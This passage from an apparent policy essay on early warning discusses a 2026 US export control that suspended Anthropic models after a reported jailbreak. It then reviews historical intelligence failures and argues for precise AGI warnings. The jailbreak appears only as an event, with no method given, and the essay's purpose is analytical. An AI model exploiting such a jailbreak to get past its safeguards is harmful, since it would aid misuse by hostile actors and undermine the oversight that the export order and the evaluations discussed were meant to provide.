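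Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon and shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduces.

The public evidence for the order is thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, though the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

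RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says that the administration reportedly learned of the jailbreak from an Amazon report, and that the White House worried about China's access to Mythos 5. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models, so its motives are unclear. According to a Reuters account cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), the letter cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

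A tester can confirm a jailbreak fairly easily by trying it. Intelligence agencies are the ones to judge whether Chinese intelligence knew about the jailbreak, or could use Mythos to do something it couldn't do already. None of these accounts mentions an assessment by those agencies, though there may have been a classified one. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

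Acting quickly on thin evidence can be sensible when the action is easy to undo, and this one lasted 18 days. The alarm may have been correct even though the department lifted the controls, since Anthropic might have fixed the problem in the meantime. But some of the harm could outlast the order. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggests that American companies may now hesitate to show their most capable models for fear of further intervention. If so, the government would know less about the next dangerous model, and an estimate of *F* should include that loss.

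### Why leaders ignore warnings

Leaders often fail to act on a warning even when the probability is high enough to justify acting. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that in the best-known intelligence failures, the worst mistakes seldom came from the people who collected the information and more often came from the leaders who received it. Acting on a warning is expensive and may provoke the enemy, the evidence is nearly always ambiguous, and earlier false alarms make the next warning easier to dismiss.

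Israel's experience in 1973 fits this explanation. That spring Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and Israel called up some of its reserves at considerable expense, but no attack came. In October the Egyptian army massed again, under cover of an exercise. Israel's leaders did not order a large-scale mobilisation until the morning of 6 October, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

A low threshold produces false alarms. A president who acts on every warning with a 10 per cent chance of being right should expect about nine out of ten to be wrong, even if his analysts do their job perfectly. If nobody tells him this beforehand, he will probably stop listening after the third or fourth false alarm.

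The political scientist Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, finds in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that broad strategic warnings are common and rarely make much difference. He finds that intelligence prevents an attack when it is precise and reaches a leader who is ready to believe it. Before Pearl Harbor, American officials had many general warnings that war with Japan was likely. Six months later, codebreakers told Admiral Chester Nimitz that Japan was about to attack Midway and roughly when. He trusted them and sent his aircraft carriers to lie in wait.

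The export control of June 2026 followed the same pattern, with officials acting quickly on a report of a specific flaw in a particular model. By contrast, later that month the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, publicly warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, according to Axios. It asked company boards to make sure that their cyber defences would work in a real incident. This request suits a broad warning, because stronger defences are useful even if the forecast is wrong.

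Dahl's finding is a problem for early warning of AGI, because the earliest warnings tend to be the vaguest. His cases are also mostly attacks, which happen at a particular time and place, and AGI may not arrive that way. But an early warning can be more precise than saying that China might reach AGI within a few years. An agency could say that a named laboratory will receive 100,000 chips by March, and that there is a 30 per cent chance the model it trains on them will be able to do AI research without human help. It could add that export controls will not affect that model unless the president acts before the chips arrive.
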